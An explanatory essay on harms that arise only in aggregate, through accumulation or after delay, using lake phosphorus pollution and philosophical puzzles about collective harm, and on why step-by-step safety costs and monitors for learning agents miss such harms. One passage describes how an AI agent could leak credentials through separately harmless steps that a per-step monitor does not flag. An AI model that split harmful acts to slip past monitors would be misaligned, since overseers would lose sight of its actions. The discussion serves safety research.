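# Harms that appear only in aggregate or after long delay, and the limits of per-step safety signals

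## What a per-step safety signal is, and three kinds of harm it can miss

A per-step safety signal is a number or label that marks how harmful one move of a learning agent is. Engineers use these signals during training to steer the agent away from harmful moves, and after deployment to stop a bad move before it takes effect. Scoring one move at a time takes little effort and is easy to check, and it is enough for many dangers, such as a robot arm striking a person, that happen at a definite moment. Some harms have no such moment because they result from a great many acts together, come from a quantity that builds up, or appear years after the scoring has ended. Pollution is a familiar example, which economists, philosophers and environmental regulators debated long before anyone trained a machine to act.

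### The standard model of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. Suppose the agent is software that controls how much fertilizer a farm spreads. Each day it receives a description of the situation (soil moisture, crop height, rain forecast), called the *state*, s, and chooses an *action*, a, which is the amount of fertilizer to spread. The fertilizer, weather and soil then lead to a new state. The state, the action and the next state together make one *transition*, or step. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of transitions in one run, and an *episode* is the period over which the designers score the agent, here perhaps one growing season.

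At each step the agent also receives a *reward*, a single number for how well things are going. For the farm, it might be the day's crop growth minus the price of the fertilizer. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Designers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying each one by a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The *value function* gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onward.

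According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), reward measures immediate performance, value measures long-run performance, and an effective agent chooses by value. A step-by-step score therefore does not have to make an agent short-sighted. A chess program that earns its only reward at checkmate can still learn good opening moves, because training passes credit for the win back to the moves that led to it. Working out which moves deserve credit is called *credit assignment*, and it can work only if the outcome falls inside the episode and is scored.

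*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model used for robots and farms to agents that run on language models, where an action is a call to an outside tool.

To make such an agent safe, designers commonly add a second number beside the reward: a cost, c(s, a), for taking action a in state s. Over a trajectory τ of n steps the costs add up to

C(τ) = c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(sₙ, aₙ).

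*SteinGate* (2026) follows the usual formulation, in which the agent maximizes reward while keeping its expected total cost within a limit. Other designers set a limit at every step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) points out that under this stricter rule, a low-cost step cannot offset a high-cost one. The simplest cost takes only two values. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) assigns 1 to any action that leads to an unsafe state and 0 to every other action. Most safeguards on AI agents in production also check each tool call separately, according to *AgentTrust* (2026).

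The farm's designers might set the cost at 1 on any day when the software spreads more than the legal maximum, and at 0 on all other days. The software could then finish every season with a total cost of zero while the lake downstream turned green.

### Diffuse, accumulating and delayed harm

*Diffuse* harm, or aggregate harm, comes from many small contributions, whether by many agents or by one agent many times. In a crowded restaurant, the talk at each table is barely audible from the next, but all the tables together make so much noise that nobody can follow a conversation. This noise doesn't accumulate over time or arrive after a delay, and it stops as soon as the guests stop talking.

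*Accumulating* harm depends on a stock, a quantity that carries over from one step to the next. If one person leaves a bath tap running, every litre is the same, but none does harm until the water reaches the rim. The effect of another litre depends on how much water is already in the bath.

*Delayed* harm appears after scoring has ended. Suppose a gardener plants a willow two metres from a house, in full view of the owner, who is pleased with it and pays that afternoon. Twenty years later, the roots crack the drains. One person caused the damage with a single act, and the owner would have paid less if the damage had appeared before payment.

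Researchers who classify the harms of AI have made similar distinctions. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) lists long delay, compounding, and growth in severity as small harms multiply across a population. It treats these as facts about how a harm develops, separate from what the harm damages. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, codes harms that exist only in aggregate as "systemic", together with damage to labour markets, institutions and the environment, and apart from faults in an AI system's own outputs. This is a sensible way to sort incidents, but it also shows why a per-step signal can miss aggregate harms, since the signal scores the system's own outputs.

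One harm can be of all three kinds. Phosphorus in fertilizer and manure feeds crops, but rain washes some of it into lakes, where it feeds algae that can use up the oxygen and make the water toxic. The Maumee River carries such runoff into western Lake Erie. The State of Ohio's *Nutrient Mass Balance Study for Ohio’s Major Rivers 2024* (2024) put the river's average load at 2,695 metric tons of phosphorus a year from 2019 to 2023. The harm is diffuse, since the study attributed 90 percent of that load to nonpoint sources, meaning runoff from the land at large rather than discharge from sewage works, factories and household systems.

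Lake Mendota in Wisconsin is the clearest case of harm that accumulates and is delayed. UW–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* (2005) describes how the lake scientist Stephen Carpenter modelled it. Only a small amount of phosphorus enters the lake in any one year, but decades of farming have left far more in the surrounding soil that has yet to wash in. Carpenter expected the problem to last for centuries, and warned that the lake could tip into a much worse condition even if all new phosphorus stopped immediately.

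This kind of delay also makes it hard to judge whether a remedy is working. On 2 September 2026, *In the fight against Lake Erie algal blooms* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that a state programme was getting credit for better farming practices and less fertilizer runoff. The *Lake Erie Harmful Algal Bloom Forecast* (2026), issued the same day by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, put that week's bloom at about 380 square miles, with toxins above the limit for recreation. Both reports can be true, because phosphorus from earlier years keeps reaching the lake, and wet years bring more of it. Anyone who scored farmers by this summer's algae could therefore easily mark down those who had just improved.

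A small model shows how the three kinds fit together. In the version in *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, a study of early warnings for tipping points, the phosphorus in a lake changes from year to year as

X(t+1) = X(t) − b·X(t) + X(t)^q / (1 + X(t)^q) + a(t).

Here X(t) is the amount of phosphorus in the water in year t, a(t) is the amount people add that year, and b is the fraction the lake loses each year. The term with q is the phosphorus that lake sediment releases back into the water, which is tiny while X is small and then rises steeply. In reinforcement learning terms, X is the state and a is the action.

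Suppose b = 0.4 and q = 2, and people add nothing more to the lake. If X is below 0.5, the lake gradually clears. If X is above 0.5, the sediment returns more than the lake loses, and X climbs to 2. The value 0.5 is a *threshold*, a level of the total at which harm starts or jumps.

Suppose people add 0.05 to a clean lake every year. The level reaches 0.19 after ten years, 0.28 after twenty and 0.48 after thirty, then passes 0.5 in year 31. The lake recovers if people stop after the thirtieth addition, but not if they stop after the thirty-first. A safety signal that depends only on the amount added gives all thirty-one additions the same score. If a thousand farms contribute equally, removing any one of them for the entire period would not change the year in which the lake crosses the threshold.

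### Rare harms and hidden harms

People sometimes confuse these harms with two others that a per-step signal can handle fairly well. One is a *rare* harm, which happens entirely within one step but is unlikely at any given step. Suppose a delivery robot has a 0.001 chance of hitting someone each time it crosses a road, and the crossings are independent. The chance of 1,000 safe crossings is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one accident is about 63 percent. That chance is just under 10 percent over 100 crossings and above 99 percent over 5,000.

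No stock accumulates here, even though a negligible danger has grown into a near certainty. The thousandth crossing is exactly as dangerous as the first, so 0.001 is the right score for both. Over 1,000 crossings, the scores add up to 1, which is the expected number of accidents.

A rare accident can have a usable per-step score well before it happens, but finding that score takes some work. Under Zhang and Guo's two-valued cost, a run ends as soon as the agent reaches an unsafe state, so the agent receives no warning cost beforehand and has little to learn from. They therefore trained a classifier to distinguish steps in runs that ended badly from random steps across all runs. They used its output to calculate the probability that a given step leads to an unsafe state, and subtracted a penalty proportional to that probability from the reward at every step. In four simulated robot environments,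 the method performed about as well as a leading method that relies on a model of the environment, and much better than other methods that don't use one.

Designers can still combine good step scores badly. *SteinGate* notes that a limit on average cost allows a policy to offset rare catastrophes against many safe runs. The problem is the averaging, which designers can replace without changing the step costs.

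A *hidden* harm also belongs to one step, but nobody observes it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner knocks a pipe behind a cabinet, and the pipe begins to drip. Qi and colleagues represent such situations with a version of the standard model in which the agent receives only an observation, which may reveal part of the state, and acts on a belief about the rest. The remedy is better observation. A leak detector would make it possible to attribute the harm to the right step. Better observation would not help in the restaurant, because no single table made the din, and a microphone on every table would only record how loud each one was.

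### Three reasons why a step signal fails

The words diffuse, accumulating and delayed describe a harm, but choosing a remedy requires knowing why the signal fails to represent it.

One reason is an *incomplete state*. The cost c(s, a) can depend only on what s contains, and the farm software's state contained soil moisture and weather but no measurement of the lake. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, separates the agent's internal state from the state of the world and notes that researchers often treat the two as one for simplicity. On the farm, that simplification makes the cost miss the harm to the lake.

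Reading an internal document and sending an email are each safe, but an AI agent that reads a document containing credentials and then sends an email may leak them. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses this case to argue that per-step monitoring fundamentally cannot detect such harms. That is true of a monitor that examines each action in isolation, but it is too strong as a general claim. If the state recorded that the agent had read the credentials, sending the email would be a harmful step and could receive a cost like any other.

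A model that has the full record of a run can still judge it badly, though. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 language models the full history of a run at every turn and asked them whether to stop it. The best, GPT-4o, stopped at the right time with the right diagnosis in 40.74 percent of 1,139 runs. On average, the models stopped too early in 47 percent of runs. All 16 are older models, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

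Another reason is *late measurement*, meaning that nobody can measure the harm by the time the score is due. The willow is a clear case. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a less clear one, in which a user keeps asking an AI assistant whether some quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is kind and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the user may find other explanations harder to consider. A slow change in a person leaves no trace that an inspector can copy and examine, as they could a dangerous answer. To measure the change, researchers must first choose an outcome, a period and a baseline. Li and colleagues offer this as a scenario to investigate and give no evidence that it is common. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) likewise attributes some emotional harms to gradual exposure, where a reviewer may find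 no single output to flag. A fuller state helps with late measurement only if it includes something that predicts the harm.

The remaining reason is that a single act has *no individual share* of the harm. Even if the state is complete and the measurement is prompt, there is no correct number to attach to the act. The *marginal contribution* of an act is the difference it makes to the total harm with all other acts held fixed. In the model lake, if the harm is the crossing of the threshold, each of the thousand farms has a marginal contribution of zero, so the contributions sum to zero even though the lake is ruined. In other cases the share is undefined. If two chemicals are harmless apart and poisonous together, the facts about the poisoning do not determine how much of it to attribute to the person who poured the first.

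People who label data for step-level monitors face this problem in practice. The annotators for *DreamGuard* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents, look for the earliest action that crosses the safety boundary on its own. If they can't reliably identify that action from the record, the run still counts in the overall results but is excluded from the step-level timing measures.

Lake Mendota and Lake Erie have all three problems, and fixing one can leave the others unsolved. For example, a phosphorus gauge in the water, with its reading sent to every farm each morning, would give farmers the missing information about the lake's state, but it would not settle how much of the damage to attribute to any one farm.

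## Whether many acts can do harm when no single act makes a difference

Each of the thousand farmers around the model lake can truthfully say that the lake would have tipped in the same year without his or her fertilizer, yet together they ruined it. Philosophers have argued over this defence since the 1970s, mostly using invented cases that isolate the point in dispute. Some reply that a single act does or might make a difference, while others accept that it makes none and look for another reason to call it wrong.

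### The no-difference argument

Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells a 1975 story by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a hundred bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred baked beans. A week later they return, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but nobody can feel the loss of one bean, so every bandit leaves "pleased to have done no harm". According to the course notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover counted each theft as a fraction of a noticeable harm rather than as zero, which makes each bandit responsible for one whole lunch. This is one of several ways to divide a total harm among the people who cause it, and these methods have problems too.

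In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gave a similar example with pain instead of beans. In what he called the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has his own victim and turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. In the second case, the Harmless Torturers, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

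Later writers usually keep only one victim. *Against the no-difference argument* (Elga 2023) uses a version in which a thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and a "discomfort machine" then runs at a power level equal to the number of hands raised. Level 0 causes no discomfort and level 1,000 causes horrible discomfort, but the victim cannot tell any level from the next. The argument that everyone may raise a hand is as follows, with Elga's names for its two premises.

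1. *No Threshold*: no power level is worse for the victim than the level just below it. Raising a hand is therefore guaranteed not to make the victim worse off.
2. *Permissible*: an act that is guaranteed not to make the victim worse off is permissible, if nothing else is at stake.
3. So each of the thousand people may raise a hand.

No Threshold rests on the ideas that neighbouring levels feel the same and that one level can be worse than another only if the victim can tell them apart. Permissible is appealing because, as *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann, 2014) explains, a person controls only the difference between acting and not acting while everyone else's conduct stays fixed, and it seems unfair to judge people by anything more. Both premises look harmless, but together they imply that torture is permissible.

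### One person who makes every choice

The problem can arise even for one person acting alone, who has nobody to coordinate with or blame. Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990, reprinted 1994) describes a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. At the start of each week he may try any settings he likes, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either leaves it there or moves it up by one, and he may never move it down. Each move up earns him $10,000.

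Every week the self-torturer has the same good reason to advance, because he gets more money and can't feel the extra current. If he always advances, he will have $10 million after a little over nineteen years, but he will be in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to setting 0. His preferences are circular, because he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn thought most people resemble the self-torturer, and mentions one more bite of food, one more puff of smoke and one more pleasant moment of idleness in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013).

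This is the philosophers' case that most resembles a single agent judged one step at a time. The man knows everything relevant, bears all the consequences and makes every choice himself, yet comparing his options week by week leads him to disaster.

Acts that are imperceptible one by one are easier to criticize when a single agent performs them all, because they can be judged together. Nobody would excuse a torturer in the Bad Old Days on the ground that each turn of his switch was imperceptible, since he made all thousand turns. Spiekermann treats driving in the same way. A short pleasure drive may have no noticeable effect, but a critic can object to the driver's emissions over a year. This criticism doesn't work against the Harmless Torturers, since each of them presses a button only once.

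Judging the self-torturer's choices as a whole still doesn't tell him when to stop. Quinn's advice was to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. But *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* points out that the usual theory of practical rationality forbids people to forgo something they would prefer, all things considered. Suppose the man has decided to stop at 300. When he gets there, moving to 301 would feel the same and earn him another $10,000, so it is unclear why his earlier plan should bind him. One of the approaches in White (2015), *The Problem of Self-Torture*, concerns when a person may rationally revise an earlier intention. Portmore, in *What’s a rational self-torturer to do?*, argues that advancing may be better than not advancing in every week and yet, in some weeks, not be what the man ought to do. If Portmore is right, correctly comparing each step with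 its alternative can still mislead the man about what to do.

### What people do together

Parfit posed a dilemma for anyone who believes that pain cannot get worse by an amount too small to notice. If pain rises from level 0 to level 1,000 in unnoticeable steps, then on this view no level is worse than the one before it. If "no worse than" is also transitive, level 1,000 is no worse than level 0, which is absurd. So either some imperceptible increases do make pain worse, or "no worse than" is not transitive. Parfit believed that imperceptible harms exist, arguing that people make small errors about their own experiences and can mind a pain slightly more without noticing the change.

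Parfit did not want the verdict on the torturers to depend on that belief, so he also offered a principle about groups. In his example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither gunman made a difference, yet both plainly acted wrongly. Parfit therefore rejected Permissible, concluding that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

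In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky objects that a torturer can deny that his act belongs to the set of acts that caused the pain, because his turn of the dial made no difference to it. Parfit defined the group as the smallest number of people of whom it is true that, had they all acted differently, nobody would have suffered. This rule sensibly excludes bystanders. According to Nefsky, however, Parfit later admitted that his principles also exclude acts that cannot make a difference on their own, which are the acts he was trying to include. Spiekermann reports a related objection from other critics. Parfit's account needs a set of acts that does the most harm, but if removing one act never lessens the harm, then 999 torturers do as much harm as 1,000, and the full thousand is not the uniquely worst set.

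Parfit himself had doubts about relying on the group. He imagined a day when only one torturer comes to work and finds all the victims already in pain from natural causes, about as much as five hundred turns of the switch would produce. When this Single Torturer presses his button, he has the same effect on each victim as a torturer who acts after five hundred others, but he has no accomplices. In 1984 Parfit was inclined to think that this man acts wrongly, but he preferred an explanation that people who disagreed could also accept. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, records that Parfit changed the passage in a later printing. In the new version he asked how it could matter whether a person adds to pain caused by other agents or to pain caused by nature, and said that he preferred to appeal to the effects of single acts.

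McMahan agrees that collaboration is irrelevant, but he denies that the total suffering each person causes explains the wrong. To isolate the issue, he assumes that each shock is just barely perceptible. He then compares the Harmless Torturers with a thousand "Inflictors", each of whom gives one such shock to each of a thousand people, with no victim in common. The Inflictors leave a million people slightly annoyed, while the Harmless Torturers leave a thousand people in agony. Each Inflictor causes the same total of small pains as each Harmless Torturer, yet does something much less serious. McMahan thinks this is because a Harmless Torturer adds to a very great harm in the life of one person after another. On this view, the seriousness of an act depends on what its victims are already suffering from other sources, which nobody could learn by examining the act alone. Because McMahan assumes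 perceptible shocks, his argument does not address No Threshold.

### Unknown thresholds and expected harm

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends the ordinary consequentialist test, which judges an act by the difference it makes, and argues that it already condemns the acts in question. He begins with cases in which harm jumps at a threshold. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25, and suppose that a chicken suffers more on a factory farm than a shopper gains by eating it. Most purchases change nothing. A shopper who knows no more than this has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is

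(1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken.

The size of the crate doesn't change the expected effect of buying a chicken. If the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, each purchase has a 1/T chance of triggering an order of T chickens. The expected effect is therefore (1/T) × T = 1 chicken, and the shopper doesn't need to know T to work this out.

Kagan then corrects his account, which suggested that only the 25th buyer makes a difference. If exactly 25 people buy chickens that day, any of them could have prevented the order by staying away. If 67 people buy, none of them could have, not even the 50th, because the next customer would have become the 50th instead. A buyer makes a difference only when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and without special information the chance of that is again 1 in 25.

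The reasoning applies to any harm with a threshold. Suppose a harm of size H occurs if at least k people act. One more act makes the difference only when exactly k − 1 others act, so

expected contribution = H × (probability that exactly k − 1 others act).

People may be uncertain about the threshold k or about how many others will act. Suppose a thousand farmers each add one load of fertilizer to a lake, knowing only that the lake will tip after some number of loads between 1 and 1,000, each equally likely. One farmer's load is decisive only if the number is exactly 1,000, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The expected contribution of each load is therefore a thousandth of the damage, even though its actual contribution is almost certainly zero.

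Parfit had already warned against ignoring such small chances. He used an estimate that one vote in a large, closely contested state has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding an American presidential election. If the better candidate would benefit two hundred million Americans, the expected benefit of that vote is twice the average benefit to one American.

Kagan's method depends on what the person knows. If a shopper learns that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, the 67th purchase is certain to make no difference, and Kagan accepts that the consequentialist then has no objection to it, apart from side effects such as encouraging others. Some readers will find this too lenient. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) defends leniency in a related case, where everyone else is certain to bring about the harm whatever one person does. It argues that refusing to join in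 would then be an empty gesture, and that the others are at fault. On this view, the harm counts against a moral theory only if everyone who causes it has been following the theory correctly.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, imagines infinitely many people with one switch each. If infinitely many of them flip their switches, they all go to hell; otherwise they all go to heaven. One flip can never turn a finite number of flips into an infinite one, so no single flip can cross the threshold, and each has an expected harm of zero. Hedden doubts that anyone has a settled opinion about so strange a case and turns to finite ones.

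### Harm that rises too gradually to notice

The discomfort machine may have no threshold to cross. Kagan concedes that expected value doesn't help if an act has no chance of making a difference that matters. Unlike Parfit, he finds it hard to take imperceptible increases in pain seriously, since pain is bad because of how it feels. He responds by denying that a harm can build up through steps if none of them changes how anyone feels.

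Suppose someone asks the victim at every setting whether he is in pain. He answers no at 0 and yes at 1,000. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, he would answer no every time, even at 1,000. So at least one setting must feel different from its neighbour. The change could be slight, such as reporting mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next. Or he may notice no difference when he compares 66 with 67 directly, but find that 66 feels like 0 and 67 does not.

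Julia Nefsky published a reply to Kagan in the same year, and Spiekermann thinks it showed that Kagan dismissed gradual cases too quickly. Gradual cases resemble the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, though removing them all certainly does. A different answer at setting 67 proves a difference in feeling only if people's reports about their experiences are reliable down to a single step. The victim may only have started using a vague word differently at that point. Spiekermann compares this with colour. People cannot tell two very similar patches apart, or the second from a third, yet they can easily distinguish patches farther along the series. If pain works the same way, every two neighbouring settings can feel the same while the first and last differ enormously, and Kagan's contradiction disappears.

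A defender of Kagan can fall back on addition. Write H(i) for the badness of level i. Then

H(1000) − H(0) = [H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(1000) − H(999)].

The left side is large, so the thousand differences on the right cannot all be zero. Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) quotes a passage in which Allan Gibbard applies this argument to people who cheat on a strained gas supply. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a reply to Nefsky, likewise holds that people who claim to have found a case where no act makes a difference have always misdescribed it. Either many acts make very small differences or a few make large ones, and the expected harm is much the same. The sum is correct, but it assumes that the badness of every level has a definite number, which someone persuaded by the colour patches need not accept.

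Nefsky's own view starts from another of Parfit's cases. Many men lie in a desert, terribly thirsty, and an equal number of people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will distribute the water equally among the men. One pint gives each man about a drop, too little to feel. The philosopher Christopher Kutz would say that each person still has a reason to pour, because pouring is a way of doing one's part in a joint project. Nefsky replies that nobody would think of pouring as doing their part if the water were useless to the project. If the point were to show solidarity, waving a supportive banner would do just as well, even though it would give the men no water.

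Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, concludes that any good answer must show how the pint could help. She distinguishes helping from making the difference, since an act can make progress toward an outcome without being the act that changes it. Parfit's variation on the case partly illustrates this. If the cart is already full, another pint runs down a drain and is wasted. Pouring a pint into a half-empty cart seems quite different, even though no man would notice if that pint were missing.

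Nefsky does not think that adding to the physical quantity is enough to count as progress toward an outcome. Her example is a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. If the machine holds ten dollars and nobody is about to add more, an eleventh dollar would raise the sum but buy no more food. Her middle position is attractive and fits how people think about donations and votes. Critics will ask what the progress consists in if the thirsty men end up feeling exactly as they would have felt without the contribution.

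### A lottery over the power levels

Elga's argument shows that No Threshold and Permissible contradict each other, given three further premises. It does not assign numbers to discomfort or rely on anybody's reports, so it avoids the dispute about what the victim can feel.

- *Harm*: if it is permissible to subject a victim to X rather than Y, then X is not worse for the victim than Y.
- *Worsen*: if one outcome in a fair lottery gives way to a much worse outcome with the same chance, and the chances of all other outcomes stay as they were, the new lottery is worse.
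- *Endpoints*: level 1,000 is much worse than level 0.

Suppose someone must choose between two lotteries for the victim. Both use the same draw of one ticket from a thousand and assign power levels as follows.

| Ticket drawn | Higher lottery | Lower lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | level 1 | level 0 |
| 2 | level 2 | level 1 |
| 3 | level 3 | level 2 |
| … | … | … |
| 1,000 | level 1,000 | level 999 |

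Each row of the table shows that, whichever ticket comes up, the higher lottery gives the victim exactly one level more than the lower one. By No Threshold, one level more is never worse, so choosing the higher lottery is guaranteed not to make the victim worse off. By Permissible, one may therefore choose it, and so, by Harm, the higher lottery is not worse than the lower.

The columns can also be compared as wholes. Both lotteries give a 1 in 1,000 chance of each level from 1 to 999. The only difference is that the higher lottery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of level 1,000, while the lower has the same chance of level 0. Endpoints and Worsen imply that the higher lottery is worse. This contradicts the result from the rows, so anyone who accepts Harm, Worsen and Endpoints must give up No Threshold or Permissible.

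Endpoints is stipulated in the story, and Harm is hard to deny when only one person's well-being is at stake, so the argument depends mostly on Worsen. Elga supports Worsen with the example of a raffle ticket that carries a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars. Nobody would swap it for a ticket with the same chance of a year of extreme discomfort. The swap would be just as foolish if both tickets also offered the same other prizes at the same odds, even if those prizes were too strange to compare with money or had no consistent ranking among themselves. Worsen therefore does not need the numerical scale that Gibbard's sum requires.

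The proof shows that if Permissible is true, the levels cannot all be "not worse" than their predecessors. It does not show that any particular level is worse than the one before it, such as level 413 being worse than level 412. On some theories of vagueness, "not every step is harmless" is true even though no statement of the form "this step is the harmful one" is true.

Elga also leaves open which of the two principles to reject. Hedden gives a reason why someone might keep No Threshold. Two outcomes can be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal, as with two very different careers. A series of outcomes can then go from good to terrible even though none is worse than the one before it. Anyone who accepts this has to reject Permissible, and Hedden argues that one attractive theory of choice under parity allows consequentialists to forbid the individual acts.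 Whichever principle is rejected, the person with a raised hand can no longer defend the act as permissible on the grounds that it was guaranteed to make nobody worse off.

### Slack between the act and the harm

These arguments don't answer Mark Budolfson's objection, because he grants that a single act might matter. He argues that its expected effect is often far below the average effect of all such acts, and that Kagan and others were wrong to treat the two as equal. He criticizes Alastair Norcross, for example, who supposes that the chicken industry responds only when 10,000 people stop eating chicken, each of whom had eaten 25 birds a year. One person who stops then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year. The expected number spared is 25 a year, exactly as many as that person used to eat.

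In Budolfson's counterexample, a man called Richard sells paper T-shirts from his basement. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month, has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest to a neighbour as stove fuel. If sales exceed 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 for the next. By Kagan's reasoning, each purchase would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts to be printed, or one shirt on average. But a customer who knows Richard's history knows that sales are very unlikely to total exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is essentially zero.

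In the formula for expected contribution, H is still 5,000 shirts, but the probability of being decisive is now far lower. How much lower depends heavily on how one treats unusual months. Suppose sales follow a bell curve around 15,000, with about 95 percent of months between 14,000 and 16,000. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is then about one in 80 billion, and the expected effect of one more purchase is 0.00000006 of a shirt. Suppose instead that one month in a hundred is unusual, and sales in that month are equally likely to be any number up to 50,000. The expected effect is then about 0.001 of a shirt, which is still tiny but more than ten thousand times as large. Years of ordinary sales figures would hardly help anyone choose between the two assumptions.

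Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar slack. Many ranchers raise as many cattle as their budget allows and, when conditions worsen, feed the animals less instead of raising fewer. Hedden replies that slack moves thresholds farther apart without removing them, and that a rarer trigger usually sets off a larger change. The expected effect falls to nearly nothing only for someone who knows roughly where the thresholds are and how many other people will act. Richard's customer knows this, but a supermarket shopper doesn't. Hedden adds that Budolfson's example covers only the short run. Lower profits this year leave less money for cattle next year and may turn some people away from ranching.

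Kagan's conclusion can hold even if the expected effect doesn't equal the average. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred, buying a chicken is wrong even if it raises the expected number of chickens that suffer by only 0.01. Hedden concedes that pure reason cannot settle the matter, because the answer depends on what people know about how their acts are connected to the harm.

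Many real harms carry over from one period to the next, but Richard's business starts afresh every month because he burns his unsold shirts. A purchase that triggers nothing therefore has no later effect, whereas fertilizer that reaches a lake this year uses up some of the slack that next year's farmers will rely on.

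## How a total harm can be divided among single acts

A person training an agent still has to decide what score to give each act, even when the threshold, the actors and the total harm are all known.

Ten identical acts can do 100 units of harm in different ways. With *rising* harm, n acts together do n² units, so each additional act adds more than the one before. With *threshold* harm, the total is 100 units if at least five acts occur and zero otherwise.

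### Three rules applied to ten acts

For rising harm, each act's marginal contribution is 100 − 81 = 19, because the other nine acts alone would have done 81 units of harm. For threshold harm, it is 100 − 100 = 0, because nine acts are more than enough to reach the threshold.

A *sequential* score is the amount each act adds to the total harm from the acts before it. For rising harm, the first act scores 1, the second scores 4 − 1 = 3, the third scores 5, and so on up to 19 for the tenth. For threshold harm, the fifth act scores 100 and the other nine score 0.

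The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is an act's average sequential score over every possible order of the acts. Each of the ten acts comes equally often in each position. For rising harm, its average is therefore the average of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which is 10. For threshold harm, each act comes fifth in a tenth of the orders, and a tenth of 100 is again 10. In general, if H(S) is the harm that a set S of acts would do, and there are N acts in all, the Shapley value of act i is

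φᵢ = Σ [ s! (N − s − 1)! / N! ] × [ H(S with i) − H(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other acts, and s is the number of acts in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the acts in S come before i.

| Rule | Rising harm | Sum | Threshold harm | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 19 each | 190 | 0 each | 0 |
| Sequential score | 1, 3, 5, … 19 | 100 | 100 for the fifth act, 0 for the rest | 100 |
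| Shapley value | 10 each | 100 | 10 each | 100 |

Sequential scores add up to the total because each increase starts where the last one ended. Shapley values also add up to the total because they are averages of sequential scores. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, name two more properties in favor of the Shapley value: interchangeable acts get equal scores, and an act that never changes anything gets zero. The Shapley value is the only rule that has all these properties and is also additive, meaning that the scores for two separate harms can be summed.

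The Shapley value makes each bandit responsible for one whole lunch, which is also Glover's verdict. An act's one-in-ten chance of coming fifth resembles the chance of being decisive in Kagan's argument, but it comes from imagining the acts in random order, not from anyone's ignorance. The main drawback of the Shapley value is that someone has to know or estimate how much harm each possible set of acts would do. Ten acts that differ from one another form 1,024 sets, and thirty form more than a billion.

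### Which rule gives the right incentive

Suppose that a different agent performs each act, gains 12 units from it, and has the act's score deducted from that gain. When each act adds more harm than the one before, the best number of acts is six, because the sixth adds 11 units of harm and the seventh would add 13. Six acts bring a gain of 72 units and do 36 units of harm, for a net gain of 36.

Charging each agent its marginal contribution leads to this outcome. When all ten act, each is charged 19, so agents drop out until six remain and each pays 11. Economists set pollution taxes at marginal damage for the same reason. The six agents pay 66 in total for 36 units of harm, but the excess does not affect anyone's choice. Under the Shapley value, each of the ten agents pays 10 for a gain of 12, so all ten continue and the total net gain is only 20.

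Sequential charges also stop the seventh agent, but they can let the wrong agents act. If the first agent would gain only 2 from acting, it still acts, because it is charged only 1. Five others then follow, and the total net gain is 26. Had the first agent stayed out, six others would have acted, for a net gain of 36. The first agent's act increased the harm from every later one, and its sequential score left that out. In the model lake, sequential scoring would attribute the loss of the lake to year 31 and none of it to the previous thirty years of fertilizer. Sequential scoring can't be applied to simultaneous acts, because they have no order.

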